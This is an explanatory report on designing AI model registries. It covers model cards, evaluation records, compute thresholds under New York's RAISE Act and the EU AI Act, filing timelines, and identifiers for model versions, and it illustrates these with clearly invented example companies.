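# How to design a registry for AI model cards, evaluation records and compute declarations

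## What an AI model registry is and what it holds

An AI model registry is a database, maintained by a government agency or some other body, in which developers record what each of their models is, what it is for, how it did in tests and how much computation went into making it. Registries in other industries are older and better known. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which proposes national registries of the most capable models, cites the files that the US Food and Drug Administration keeps on drugs, medical devices and food facilities, and the European rule that chemical suppliers must register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. Officials can use files like these to learn who makes a product and whom to contact, or take to court, if it does harm.

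An entry is everything the registry holds about one version of one model. A record is a single item filed in an entry. Most of an entry consists of a model card describing the model, evaluation records giving its test results, and a compute declaration giving the amount of computation used to develop it.

Registration is weaker than licensing. A licensing agency decides who may offer a product, whereas an agency that runs a registry may simply receive and keep filings. A model's presence in a registry therefore does not show that anyone has judged it safe.

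Software engineers use "model registry" to mean a tool in which a company team stores its own models, numbers their versions and attaches standard descriptions to them. *Model Lakes* (2024), a paper on managing large collections of models, describes these tools as typically private. They help colleagues work together, and the company chooses what goes in and can rename or delete an item without telling anyone. By contrast, in a governance registry, the subject of this report, someone outside the companies sets the fields and keeps the history. Public platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers share models and descriptions of them, fall somewhere in between because anyone can read the descriptions, but *Model Lakes* notes a critical gap in verifying them. A company that tracks its versions carefully in its own tool will find it much easier to file an accurate entry with the state.

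### Training, versions, evaluations and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. For a language model, both are usually text. The developer finds the numbers by training. A program shows the model an example, such as a passage with the next word missing, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the prediction would have been better. After a great many rounds, the model can write, translate or program. Developers often follow a long first run on a huge body of text with shorter runs, called fine-tuning, on more selective examples.

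Each time the developer changes the weights, the result is strictly speaking a different model, perhaps better at one task and worse at another. A version is one such state that the developer has fixed and named. Product names are a poor guide to versions. McKernon and colleagues point out that GPT-3, which OpenAI presented under a single name, was a family of eight models whose sizes differed by up to three orders of magnitude, and that by 2024 the name covered at least fifty. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) describes products such as ChatGPT as systems of several models and other components, including input and output filters, all of which change while the product is on the market.

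An evaluation tests a model by giving it a set of tasks, such as exam questions or faulty programs to repair, and scoring the answers. The score depends on the model's weights, but it can also change with the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts and access to tools such as web search. McKernon and colleagues remark that two people with different aims and skills could get wildly different results from customised versions of the same model. A percentage is therefore of little use without the settings that produced it.

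FLOP is short for floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Training consists almost entirely of such steps, so their total measures how much computation went into a model. A compute declaration gives this total, not FLOPS, which means operations per second and measures a chip's speed. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York's new law on the most powerful models applies to those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A machine performing a trillion operations every second would need about three million years to complete that many. Lawmakers use the total because it roughly tracks what a model can do, but the relationship changes as better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computation.

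### The three records, for an invented model

The table below is an invented example. A fictional developer, Halden Labs, releases version 1.0 of its Model A in March 2026 and files these records with a registry.

| Record | What Halden Labs files for Model A, version 1.0 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model card | A language model that writes and answers questions in English and German. Intended for office work and customer service; not for medical or legal advice. Known weakness: it makes up references when users ask for sources. |
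| Evaluation record | 500 school-level chemistry questions. Run by Halden Labs on 20 February 2026, on version 1.0, with one attempt per question and no web search. 410 correct answers (82%). |
| Compute declaration | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Worked out from the hardware: 50,000 chips for 60 days, each with a top speed of 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% of top speed on average. |

The model card is the oldest of these forms. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it as a one- or two-page document in which a developer describes the model's version and type, its intended and out-of-scope uses, the data behind it, its measured performance and its known limits. They wanted performance reported separately for different groups, for instance for each combination of age and sex, because an average can hide a failure that affects only a few people.

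An evaluation record covers one test in more detail than a model card has room for. It records who ran the test, on which version of the model, under what settings, and with what result. Cards were not designed for this, since their guidance predates today's general-purpose models and, according to *EvalCards* (2025), lacks a dedicated structure for reporting safety tests. The record in the table is first-party because Halden Labs tested its own model. If an independent laboratory had run the same questions, its record would be third-party, and most readers would give it more weight.

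The compute declaration contains a total and the developer's method of calculating it, so a reader can check the result. For example, a 60-day training run lasts about 5.2 million seconds. Multiplying that by 50,000 chips, 2 × 10^15 operations per second per chip and a utilization rate of 0.4 gives about 2.1 × 10^26 operations. Developers have not always disclosed even the total. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the training compute, along with the model's size and hardware. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, contrasts this omission with the much fuller account that the BigScience project gave of its model BLOOMZ.

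### Fact, claim and finding

A registry entry involves a fact (what the developer did), a claim (what the developer filed about it) and a finding (what the registry's staff conclude the filing supports). An entry that lists a score of 82% for Model A therefore does not establish that the model scores 82%.

Suppose that on 25 February, five days after the chemistry test, Halden Labs fine-tuned Model A again to make it politer, and released the result under the same name, version 1.0. The fact is then that an earlier set of weights answered 410 questions correctly, and nobody tested the released model on those questions. The claim that version 1.0 scored 82% is false. The registry's staff don't know about the extra fine-tuning, but their finding is still true if they write only that the record is complete, that its version number matches the one on the model card, and that nobody outside Halden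 Labs has confirmed the score. If they wrote "Model A scores 82%", they would repeat the developer's mistake with the authority of the state.

This could plausibly happen without anyone at Halden Labs lying. Reuel and colleagues list among their open research questions how to verify that the version an evaluator tested is the version in use.

Some claims are too vague for registry staff to check. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report on how AI companies could back up what they say about themselves, defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements on which evidence and argument can bear. "Model A is safe" does not qualify until the developer specifies what it is safe against and by what measure. "Version 1.0 answered 410 of these 500 questions, with one attempt each and no web search" does qualify, because somebody else could repeat the test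 and get a different number. Much of the work of designing a registry is asking developers for claims of the second kind. Brundage and colleagues expect verification to show that a claim is likely or unlikely, rather than certain, and they concede that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

A finding also needs a date, because the staff may revise it. If an independent laboratory repeats the chemistry test in May and counts 355 correct answers, the claim stays in the entry as Halden Labs filed it. The staff revise the finding to record that an outside test under the same settings gave 71%, which does not match the claimed result.

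### Who reads a registry

The fields that matter most to a regulator are routine ones: the developer's legal name, a person to call, the exact version, and the figure that determines whether a legal duty applies. The regulator can trace what led to an accident only if someone kept the old entries when adding new ones. One of the opening questions in Brundage and colleagues' report is whether a regulator can do this after a crash involving an autonomous vehicle.

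A buyer has a narrower interest. A hospital offered a patient helpline built on Model A, for example, needs to know whether the version in the contract is the version in the registry. The model card excludes medical advice, which may be reason enough to reject the offer. McKernon and colleagues would go further and require business customers to check that any model that should be in the registry is there. To do that, customers need a public list and a unique identifier for each model.

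Researchers want records in bulk and in a form they can compare, which voluntary documents rarely provide. NTIA notes that Meta's card for its first LLaMA model gave the percentage of training data from each source, while the card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. When documents are this uneven, an outsider cannot tell whether a developer is withholding information or doesn't have it.

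People affected by a model they did not choose, such as a job applicant rejected by a program, need plain language and somewhere to complain. Mitchell and colleagues also had them in mind, and hoped a card could help them pursue remedies.

One document will not serve all these readers. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation formats and 21 empirical studies of their use. They give the GPT-4 and Llama 2 technical reports as examples of papers that suit AI researchers, can run past 50 pages, and may be of little use to anyone else. They also separate documentation from transparency, since a company can document a system completely and show the result to no one. A registry may likewise hold records that are open only to officials, and NTIA gives information about large training runs as an example. Winecoff and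 Bogen found little direct evidence that documentation leads to better governance, so the benefits its advocates describe are still largely hypotheses.

### Where the idea came from

Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, wrote their paper after several discoveries that commercial systems failed for some groups of people. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. She and a collaborator then showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Users learned of these faults only after the products were in use. The paper included sample cards for two programs, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. It called for voluntary disclosure and did not require developers to reveal proprietary training techniques. Many developers adopted the format, with very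 uneven results.

Public registries of algorithms began at about the same time, for other purposes. McKernon and colleagues trace the first significant one to a 2019 order by the mayor of New York City, which covered the tools used by city agencies. A Chinese registry followed in 2021, aimed mainly at the influence of algorithms on public opinion. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues proposed a national database of the most capable models, which would hold much of the content of a model card and require developers to file before release.

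In the same year Reuel and colleagues were more doubtful. They mentioned registries as one way to keep track of models that change after release, but wrote that "it's not clear what information should be stored in such a registry", nor how anyone could verify it. A list of fields like the one McKernon and colleagues drew up partly solves the first problem. Verification is harder. In the same review, Reuel and colleagues explain that methods for mathematically proving how a model will behave become unworkable at the size of current models, and that how to verify a model's architecture or how its developer trained it remains an open question.

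Since then, registries have moved from proposals into law. According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), developers of general-purpose models in the European Union have had to document them since August 2025. On 10 November 2026, New York opened a portal where large developers must register before 1 January 2027. The state also requires developers to publish a transparency report, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley, says they can do this by putting the required information in a model card, a voluntary format. Meanwhile, researchers have published shared formats for test results, including *EvalCards*, an early example.

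New York's register is for now a list of companies. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the statute that creates the register, developers file their names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state publishes who has filed. The state has set up a research centre to test advanced models independently, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what the companies disclose publicly.

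## Deciding who must register, for which models, and when

The designer of a registry first has to decide what to register. New York's legislators chose companies. They could have chosen models, as McKernon and colleagues proposed, or the finished systems that contain models, or the uses people make of them. The designer then has to decide what triggers the duty to file, when filings are due, how often filers must renew them and which fields they contain. The early decisions limit the later ones. For instance, a register of companies has nowhere to put a model's release date.

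### Developers, models, systems or uses

Companies are the easiest thing to register. Few of them train the largest models, they already have legal identities, and they change their addresses far less often than their products. Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model wholly or partly in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. The ownership fields are the most detailed in the text published by the New York State Senate. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years, while a publicly traded one must name only holders of 50% or more. The state divides the cost of running the scheme among the large developers, which is practical because they are few and rich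 but would not be if it had to collect from thousands of small companies.

A developer fills in the same statement however many frontier models it has, and the statement has no field for listing them. A person with a complaint about a particular version can therefore learn whom to sue but not what the version is. The state may be able to change this without new legislation, because section 1428 lets its new AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, decide what else the statement must contain.

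A register of models comes closer to what worries regulators. A model's abilities depend largely on its weights, one set of weights can run inside hundreds of products, and the company that trained the model holds most of the facts worth filing. But somebody has to define where one model ends and the next begins, and there are a great many models. The European Union's AI Act limits the number by requiring notice only of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe these risks as specific to the most advanced general-purpose models that can have a significant impact on the Union market. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists notification first among the extra duties of these models' developers. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of the models and keep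 it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It is not clear whether the Commission has published the list yet.

Most of the AI Act concerns systems, not models. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. An AI agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and also counts as a system, so both sets of rules can apply to a single product. The "provider" must file. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A firm that sells another company's work under its own brand is therefore the one that must file.

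Article 49 of the Act requires providers of systems for certain high-risk uses to register themselves and their systems in an EU-wide database, which the Commission must set up under Article 71. The fields listed in Annex VIII include the provider's name and contact details, the system's trade name, intended purpose and market status, and the countries where the provider has offered it. A register of systems suits the people they affect better than a register of models, because a rejected job applicant, for example, is more likely to know the name of the recruitment program than the name of the language model inside it. But the program's provider may know very little about how someone else trained that model, and several systems can use the same model without anything in their entries to show it.

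A registry can also require a system's users to register. McKernon and colleagues describe a register of tools used by New York City's agencies. Its entries at first listed the agency and the tool's name, purpose, overall function and date of first use. Later entries added the training data and the type of model. The AI Act similarly requires public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems. Citizens can use such registers to see where the government applies AI to them, but the registers don't cover private users.

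McKernon and colleagues reported in 2024 that China requires developers to register algorithms that generate synthetic content and those with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The developer files its name, the algorithm's field of application and a self-assessment report. The authorities therefore learn about services that could sway large numbers of people, whatever the size of the underlying model.

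### What triggers the duty

Legislators need a test to identify covered models, meaning those to which a duty to file applies. The most common test is training compute. In the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), a frontier model is a broadly trained general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. The European AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

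The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, long before anyone can test the model. It is also a single number that is easy to compare with a threshold, although developers and regulators can disagree about how to count it. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues noted that no existing model exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and chose that figure to cover the next generation of models while excluding those already on the market. Two years later, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register under a threshold of the same size. Better algorithms will also let some models that deserve attention stay below the threshold.

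McKernon and colleagues therefore proposed several thresholds, any one of which would be enough:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data, a token being a word or a piece of one;
- at least 10^12 parameters active while the model runs;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the developer trained the model mainly on data from a dangerous field, or if it has been shown to make work in such a field easier.

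The dangerous fields include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy and improve itself. The lower figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which applied it to models trained mostly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European and New York rules include no lower figure for small specialised models, so a biological design tool trained with 10^24 FLOP would fall below both thresholds.

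The process for revising a threshold matters nearly as much as the threshold itself. The Commission can change the European figure without going through the full legislative procedure. New York's figure is in the statute, so the legislature would have to pass any change. From 2028, the state's AI office must produce an annual report that includes any changes to the law it recommends, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*.

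New York uses both compute and revenue to decide who must register. A developer must register only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Accountants already audit this figure, and the rule spares universities and small firms. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A start-up with two billion dollars from investors and hardly any customers could train a model with well over 10^26 FLOP and not have to register.

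The law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 would have covered that start-up. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a version that applied to any company that had spent over $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one of similar ability, if the compute cost more than $5 million. A later bill published by the New York State Senate replaced the whole article with one whose definitions use revenue and do not mention distillation. This brought New York into line with California, but it left out companies with powerful models and little revenue, as well as cheap models that gained their abilities through distillation.

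A developer that passes the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold doesn't have to register. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, it must still publish a basic report on each model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A company that isn't on the New York list could therefore still have a frontier model on sale in the state.

A registry can base its trigger on use because even small models can do serious harm in the wrong place. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives exam scoring, the sorting of job applications, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. But the authorities must draw up a list of uses and keep revising it, and most systems go unregistered. When it drafted the Act, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

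The provider also has to judge whether its own product belongs on the list. A program used in a sensitive field such as recruitment may do something so minor, like converting documents between formats, that the provider considers it not high-risk. The Act as first passed required providers to register these systems too. In its 2025 proposal to simplify the Act, the Commission wanted to drop this duty, and presented the change as a lighter registration burden. The amending regulation of July 2026 kept the duty but cut the number of fields to fill in. I think the legislators were right to keep it, because without an entry nobody outside the company would know that it had exempted itself.

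New York has no such rule. National Law Review advises companies to write a memorandum recording their compute assumptions, their affiliates' revenue, their links to New York and any exception they rely on. A company that decides it is not covered keeps that memorandum in its own files. A registry could ask any developer within, say, a factor of three of a threshold to submit a one-page version.

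The remaining option is to make capability the trigger. McKernon and colleagues considered this the ideal, but judged in 2024 that the available tests were not good enough, and treated compute, data and size as stand-ins until the tests improved. Even with better tests, if a high score creates a duty, a developer that tests its model half-heartedly will have fewer duties than one that tests it thoroughly. Neither New York nor the EU uses a test score as its threshold. The European Commission can, however, designate a model below the compute threshold, and may consider how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use. A developer that disagrees may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, detailed reasons.

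Two invented companies show how far the results can differ. Halden Labs has annual revenue of $700 million and trained Model A with 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Tarn Systems has annual revenue of $40 million and trained Model B with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Tarn sells Model B as a general-purpose model and inside its own program for ranking job applications. Both companies do business in New York and the EU.

| Duty | Halden Labs, Model A (invented) | Tarn Systems, Model B (invented) |
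|---|---|---|
| Register as a company in New York | Yes | No: too little compute and too little revenue |
| Publish a model report under New York law | Yes | No: too little compute |
| Notify the European Commission of the model | Yes | Yes: more than 10^25 FLOP |
| Register a system in the EU database | No, unless Halden itself offers Model A for a high-risk use | Yes, for the program that ranks applications |

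If Tarn trained a larger successor with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, New York would require it to publish a report on the model, but Tarn would still not appear on the state's list. Tarn's entry in the European database is also not due soon, because the 2026 amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports.

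### Before training, before release or after

Regulators in other industries often require early registration. McKernon and colleagues point out that American companies must register a pesticide before manufacturing it and a new drug before starting clinical trials, while nuclear facilities register from the design phase. The reason to do the same with AI is that a model can cause harm before its release, for example if someone steals the weights or the developer loses control of it during a test. Early registration also gives a regulator time to prepare.

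The objection to registering a model before training is that the entry would be mostly empty. The developer has no test results yet and only an estimate of the compute, and it may never release the model. McKernon and colleagues chose registration before public deployment, meaning before members of the public can use the model directly or through another program. They accepted that governments should eventually look at earlier stages of development, but thought this would take much more public infrastructure and cooperation from companies.

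Providers likewise register a high-risk system in the EU database before they put it on the market. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before that point. Similarly, under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a developer must publish its model report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Giving outsiders access mainly so they can develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment, so independent testers can work on it before the report is due.

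Some existing duties begin much earlier. New York counts a company as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run intended to pass the threshold. Section 1428 bars a large developer from developing a frontier model without a current statement, so it must be on the register while its first such model is still in training.

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the compute condition or of the developer learning that it will. Halden Labs trained the invented Model A for 60 days at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so the run passed 10^25 FLOP on the third day. The notice was therefore due by about day 17 at the latest, six weeks before training ended. Because Halden had planned the whole run in advance, the two weeks arguably started before the first day.

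Filing after release produces the most accurate entry with the least effort, but it exposes the public to an unregistered model until the developer files. China accepts this exposure for a short time, since developers there file within ten days of publication, according to McKernon and colleagues.

Any rule tied to release will miss models that a company uses only internally. New York partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the state's AI office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The summaries are due every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule, and the department's current guidance asks for them within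 30 days of the end of each quarter. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law.

A registry can collect information in two stages. At the start of training, it can take a short notice with the company's name, a provisional name for the model and the planned compute. It can then collect the model card and test results at release. Officials would also know about models that were never released, and could ask what happened to them.

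### When the filer must renew or file again

New York's disclosure statement lasts two years. The developer must renew it sooner if ownership of the model changes or if anything it reported changes materially. A two-year cycle is reasonable for names and addresses but would be far too slow for models, since a developer may release and retire several versions in that time.

McKernon and colleagues recommended that developers confirm or update each entry twice a year. They were responding in part to a draft rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, published in September 2024. The rule would have required quarterly reports covering the past three months and plans for the next six. They thought quarterly reporting would put constant pressure on companies for little extra information, while yearly updates would let entries go stale.

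To reduce the number of full filings, the recommendations would let a developer group similar models into a family. The developer would file a complete set of records only for the most capable member on each measure, such as size, compute or amount of data. A new version would need its own complete filing only if it exceeded the most capable earlier one by a margin, with 20% suggested. Otherwise the developer would report just the new version's name. A version released long enough after the first would start a new family, but the recommendations give this limit as two years in one place and three in another. All members must have the same security arrangements and degree of openness, which should discourage a company from putting all its models into one family.

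The 20% rule should compare each new version with the last one that had a full filing, rather than with its immediate predecessor. Suppose that Halden Labs releases three successors to Model A, each using 15% more compute than the one before. If each is compared with its immediate predecessor, none needs a full filing, although the third uses 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 52% more than the version on record. If each is compared with the last full filing, the second successor already needs one, at 32% more. Even with this baseline, the rule misses short fine-tuning runs, which use little compute but can change a model's behaviour a good deal. The registry would list the version that Halden fine-tuned for politeness by name only, alongside test results from another version.

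New York requires a new report for a "substantially modified" frontier model, but lets developers judge which modifications are substantial. Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides. Under the stricter European definition, which covers high-risk systems, a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the rules, or if it alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The provider may then have to repeat the whole assessment.

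The designers of a new registry also have to decide how to treat models already in use. McKernon and colleagues avoided the problem by setting their thresholds just above the models of the day. The AI Act gave developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 two extra years to comply. High-risk systems already on sale when the Act's rules for them begin generally have to comply only if someone significantly modifies them. An unmodified system can therefore stay out of the database for years, and readers can conclude very little from its absence.

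### Which fields to ask for

McKernon and colleagues wanted a minimal registry in which each field serves a stated purpose and developers mostly report what they already know. Long forms take staff away from research, strain the agency that reads them and collect secrets that could be stolen. Even so, their list of fields is much longer than the one in New York's register. New York has developers publish most facts about models on their own websites instead, and leaves some out altogether.

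| Information | 2024 proposal by McKernon and colleagues | New York from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's identity, address, contacts | Registry | State register |
| Owners | Optional | State register |
| Each version's name and whether it is on the market | Registry | Release date only, on the developer's website |
| What the model is for | Registry | Developer's website, with languages, types of output and restrictions on use |
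| Test results | Registry: methods and results of any evaluations by the developer | Developer's website: summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, from large developers only |
| Security | Registry | Developer's website, as part of its safety framework |
| Training compute | Registry, including retraining | Not required, though it decides who is covered |
| Parameters, architecture, hardware | Registry | Not required |
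| Training data | Registry: amount, type and origin | Not required |
| Which parts of the model are open | Registry | Not required |

The oddest omission is the compute figure, which the state doesn't ask for in the disclosure statement or the published report even though the duty depends on it. The office could add it under its power to decide what the statement contains.

A field recording how open a model is would be useful but is easy to overlook. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can switch off access when somebody finds a dangerous fault, but nobody can do this once the weights are public. A yes-or-no field would not be enough, since developers often release some parts of a model and keep others. Meta, for example, published the weights of its Llama 3 models but not the training data or code.

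European law goes further than New York's on training data. Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of the content used to train it.

Leaving model reports on company websites saves the state money and lets anyone read them without asking an official. But the statute does not require developers to keep superseded reports online, and the state's list of companies need not link to their current reports. Someone investigating an accident in 2029 may need a 2027 report and have to ask the company for it. A registry could avoid this at little cost by storing a dated copy of each report when the developer publishes it.

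### Registration without a licence, and in several places

McKernon and colleagues advised against combining a registry with licensing or compulsory safety standards. They argued that licensing works where an industry understands its risks well enough to say what a safe product looks like, and that tests of AI models had not reached that point. New York's law resembles licensing in that no large developer may operate without a current statement, but section 1428 provides no procedure for refusing a developer that files a complete statement and pays its share.

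They also wanted national registries to require the same information, so that a company could prepare it once. This has partly happened among American states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no register of developers, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar and adds independent audits.

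There is much less overlap between the United States and Europe. New York's statement identifies a company, the EU database identifies systems by their uses, and the Commission's notices identify models by their compute. Halden Labs could file correctly under both New York law and the AI Act without giving the authorities any common identifier, so an official in Brussels would have to start from the company's name to match the two filings.

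## Structuring entries for models, versions and model cards

An identifier is a code that belongs to only one thing. Without one, the official in Brussels has to match Halden Labs' two filings by company name. A registry can issue identifiers cheaply, but its designer first has to decide which things need one.

### Building the data model

Each developer needs its own record, which the records for its models refer to by identifier. Suppose the registry were instead a spreadsheet with one row per model, and the row for Model A held the name and address of its developer, Halden, along with the release date, training compute, a test score and the model card. Staff would have to retype the address when Halden filed a second model, and correct both rows when Halden moved. McKernon and colleagues would ask for the developer's business registration or tax number and any trade names. The registry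 should store these but still issue its own identifier for each developer, because companies merge and move abroad.

The spreadsheet fails again when Halden updates the model. The registry has to separate the model family (the models a developer presents under one name) from the version, because most of what readers want to know applies to only one set of weights.

A training run is one stretch of training that starts from random weights or the weights of an earlier version and ends with new weights. Runs need their own records because a version may come from one long run and several short ones, and several versions may share the same long run. If the registry stored compute only as a total for each version, anyone adding up the totals for Halden's versions would count the long run several times.

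An evaluation run is one test of one version. A document is one edition of a model card or similar text, and it may cover several versions. The *Model Documentation Form* has a field where the developer lists the public versions that the documentation covers. The form comes with the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code for meeting the AI Act's documentation duties.

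The last item is the deployment, a period during which people can use a version through a particular channel. If a customer receives a harmful answer on 3 June, the deployment records show which version was running that day. They can also list the filters and standing instructions used with the model, which a developer can change without altering the weights.

In the invented example below, Halden fine-tunes Model A and releases the result as version 1.1. Tarn Systems licenses the weights of version 1.0, fine-tunes them on commercial contracts and sells the result as Tarn Contracts.

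| | Model A 1.0 | Model A 1.1 (update) | Tarn Contracts 1.0 (derivative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | V-101 | V-102 | V-103 |
| Developer | D-1, Halden Labs | D-1, Halden Labs | D-2, Tarn Systems |
| Family | F-1, Model A | F-1, Model A | F-2, Tarn Contracts |
| Made from | No earlier version | V-101, by fine-tuning | V-101, by fine-tuning |
| Training run | T-1 | T-2 | T-3 |
| Evaluation run | E-1, chemistry questions | None filed | E-2, contract questions |
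| Model card | C-1 | C-2 | C-3 |
| Deployment | P-1, Halden's online service, 10 March to 30 June 2026 | P-2, Halden's online service, from 1 July 2026 | P-3, Tarn's contract program, from 1 September 2026 |

The identifiers are arbitrary, so Halden can rename Model A without breaking a link. If someone finds a dangerous fault in version 1.0, searching the "made from" field for V-101 will find two more versions that may have inherited it, one of them from another company. The table also shows that the 82% score on chemistry questions applies to V-101, not to version 1.1. This structure would also have shown the fine-tuning for politeness in February, if Halden had reported it.

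Hugging Face already stores some of these links. According to its *Model Cards* guide for people who upload models, a card can name the base model and the new model's relationship to it. The new model may be a fine-tune, an adapter (a small set of extra weights used with the base model), a quantized copy (which stores the weights less precisely to save memory), or a merge of several models. Because a merge has more than one parent, the "made from" field has to accept a list.

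One model can influence another without sharing its weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hidden heritage problem". A developer may train a model on text that another company's model wrote, or have another model grade its answers, and users then cannot tell why the trained model refuses or answers as it does. The paper's safety card template has separate fields for the base model and for these influences. By contrast, the dependency field in the Commission's form covers only modification and fine-tuning. Developers describe any models that generated their training data in a 300-word text, where a program cannot easily follow the link. A registry could record these influences in a "learned from" field beside "made from".

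### One model under several names

Most people who publish test results have never seen the registry's identifiers. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which combines about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models, gives the example of a model that different sources call "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Anyone who searches for one of these names misses the results under the other two. The second name is also more precise, because its digits refer to one dated snapshot of the model.

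If the registry issues an identifier for every version and testers quote it, new results for each version will stay together. Names that developers choose are less reliable. The Commission's form gives "Llama 3.1-405B" as an example of a unique identifier, but this is a product name, which a developer could keep after changing the weights. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a shared format and public collection for test results, tells contributors to use the exact name under which a developer's online service offers a model. OpenAI and Anthropic put dates in many of these names, as in "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". Google's "gemini-2.5-pro" has no date, so two results filed under it months apart could come from different weights.

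The registry needs an alias table for results already in circulation, which maps each name in use to the right identifier. The program that Reuel, Chim and colleagues built looks for a name exactly as written, then ignores capitals and punctuation, then removes any of a short list of known suffixes. If it still finds no match, it keeps the original name and refers it to a person. In a check of 200 items of each kind, the program was correct for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks, the tests that produce the scores. The team had refined its rules on the same collection, so the program would probably be less accurate on new names.

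Such a program can mistake one model for two, which leaves readers with too few results but can be fixed by adding an alias. Mistaking two models for one is harder to notice, because one model's results simply appear in the other's entry. Reuel, Chim and colleagues kept their list of suffixes short to avoid this second error, though their rules do combine quantized copies with the original. That is reasonable on a site for comparing scores, but a registry should list quantized copies separately because their lower precision can change performance. Hugging Face advises people who upload such copies to document the difference.

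Aliases need dates as well. In the invented example, "Model A" without a number means version 1.0 until 30 June 2026 and version 1.1 after that.

A hash identifies the exact weights file. It is a short code computed from the file's contents, so identical files have the same hash, and changing a single weight changes it. When a developer publishes its weights, a buyer can hash the downloaded file and check the result against the entry. But a hash cannot show that two files are nearly the same. A quantized copy or the same weights saved in another format will have a different hash, so the registry still needs the "made from" links.

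Hashes are much less useful for models offered only through an online service, because users have no file to check. The Commission's form instead accepts the service's web address as evidence of authenticity, but the developer can replace the weights behind an address overnight. Halden could file the hash of the weights it is running, and an inspector with access to its computers could check it, but its customers could not. Even a correct hash would not fully determine how the service behaves. Batzner and colleagues point out that the same weights can give different results with different providers or software versions. The deployment record should therefore name the provider and the software version.

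### When a change makes a new version

The safest rule is to treat any change to the weights as a new version with its own identifier, whatever the developer calls it. A new filter or system prompt changes only the deployment, and a reworded card is only a new edition of the card. Developers that fine-tune every week will object to the paperwork, but most of their entries could contain just an identifier, a date, the parent version and a sentence on what changed.

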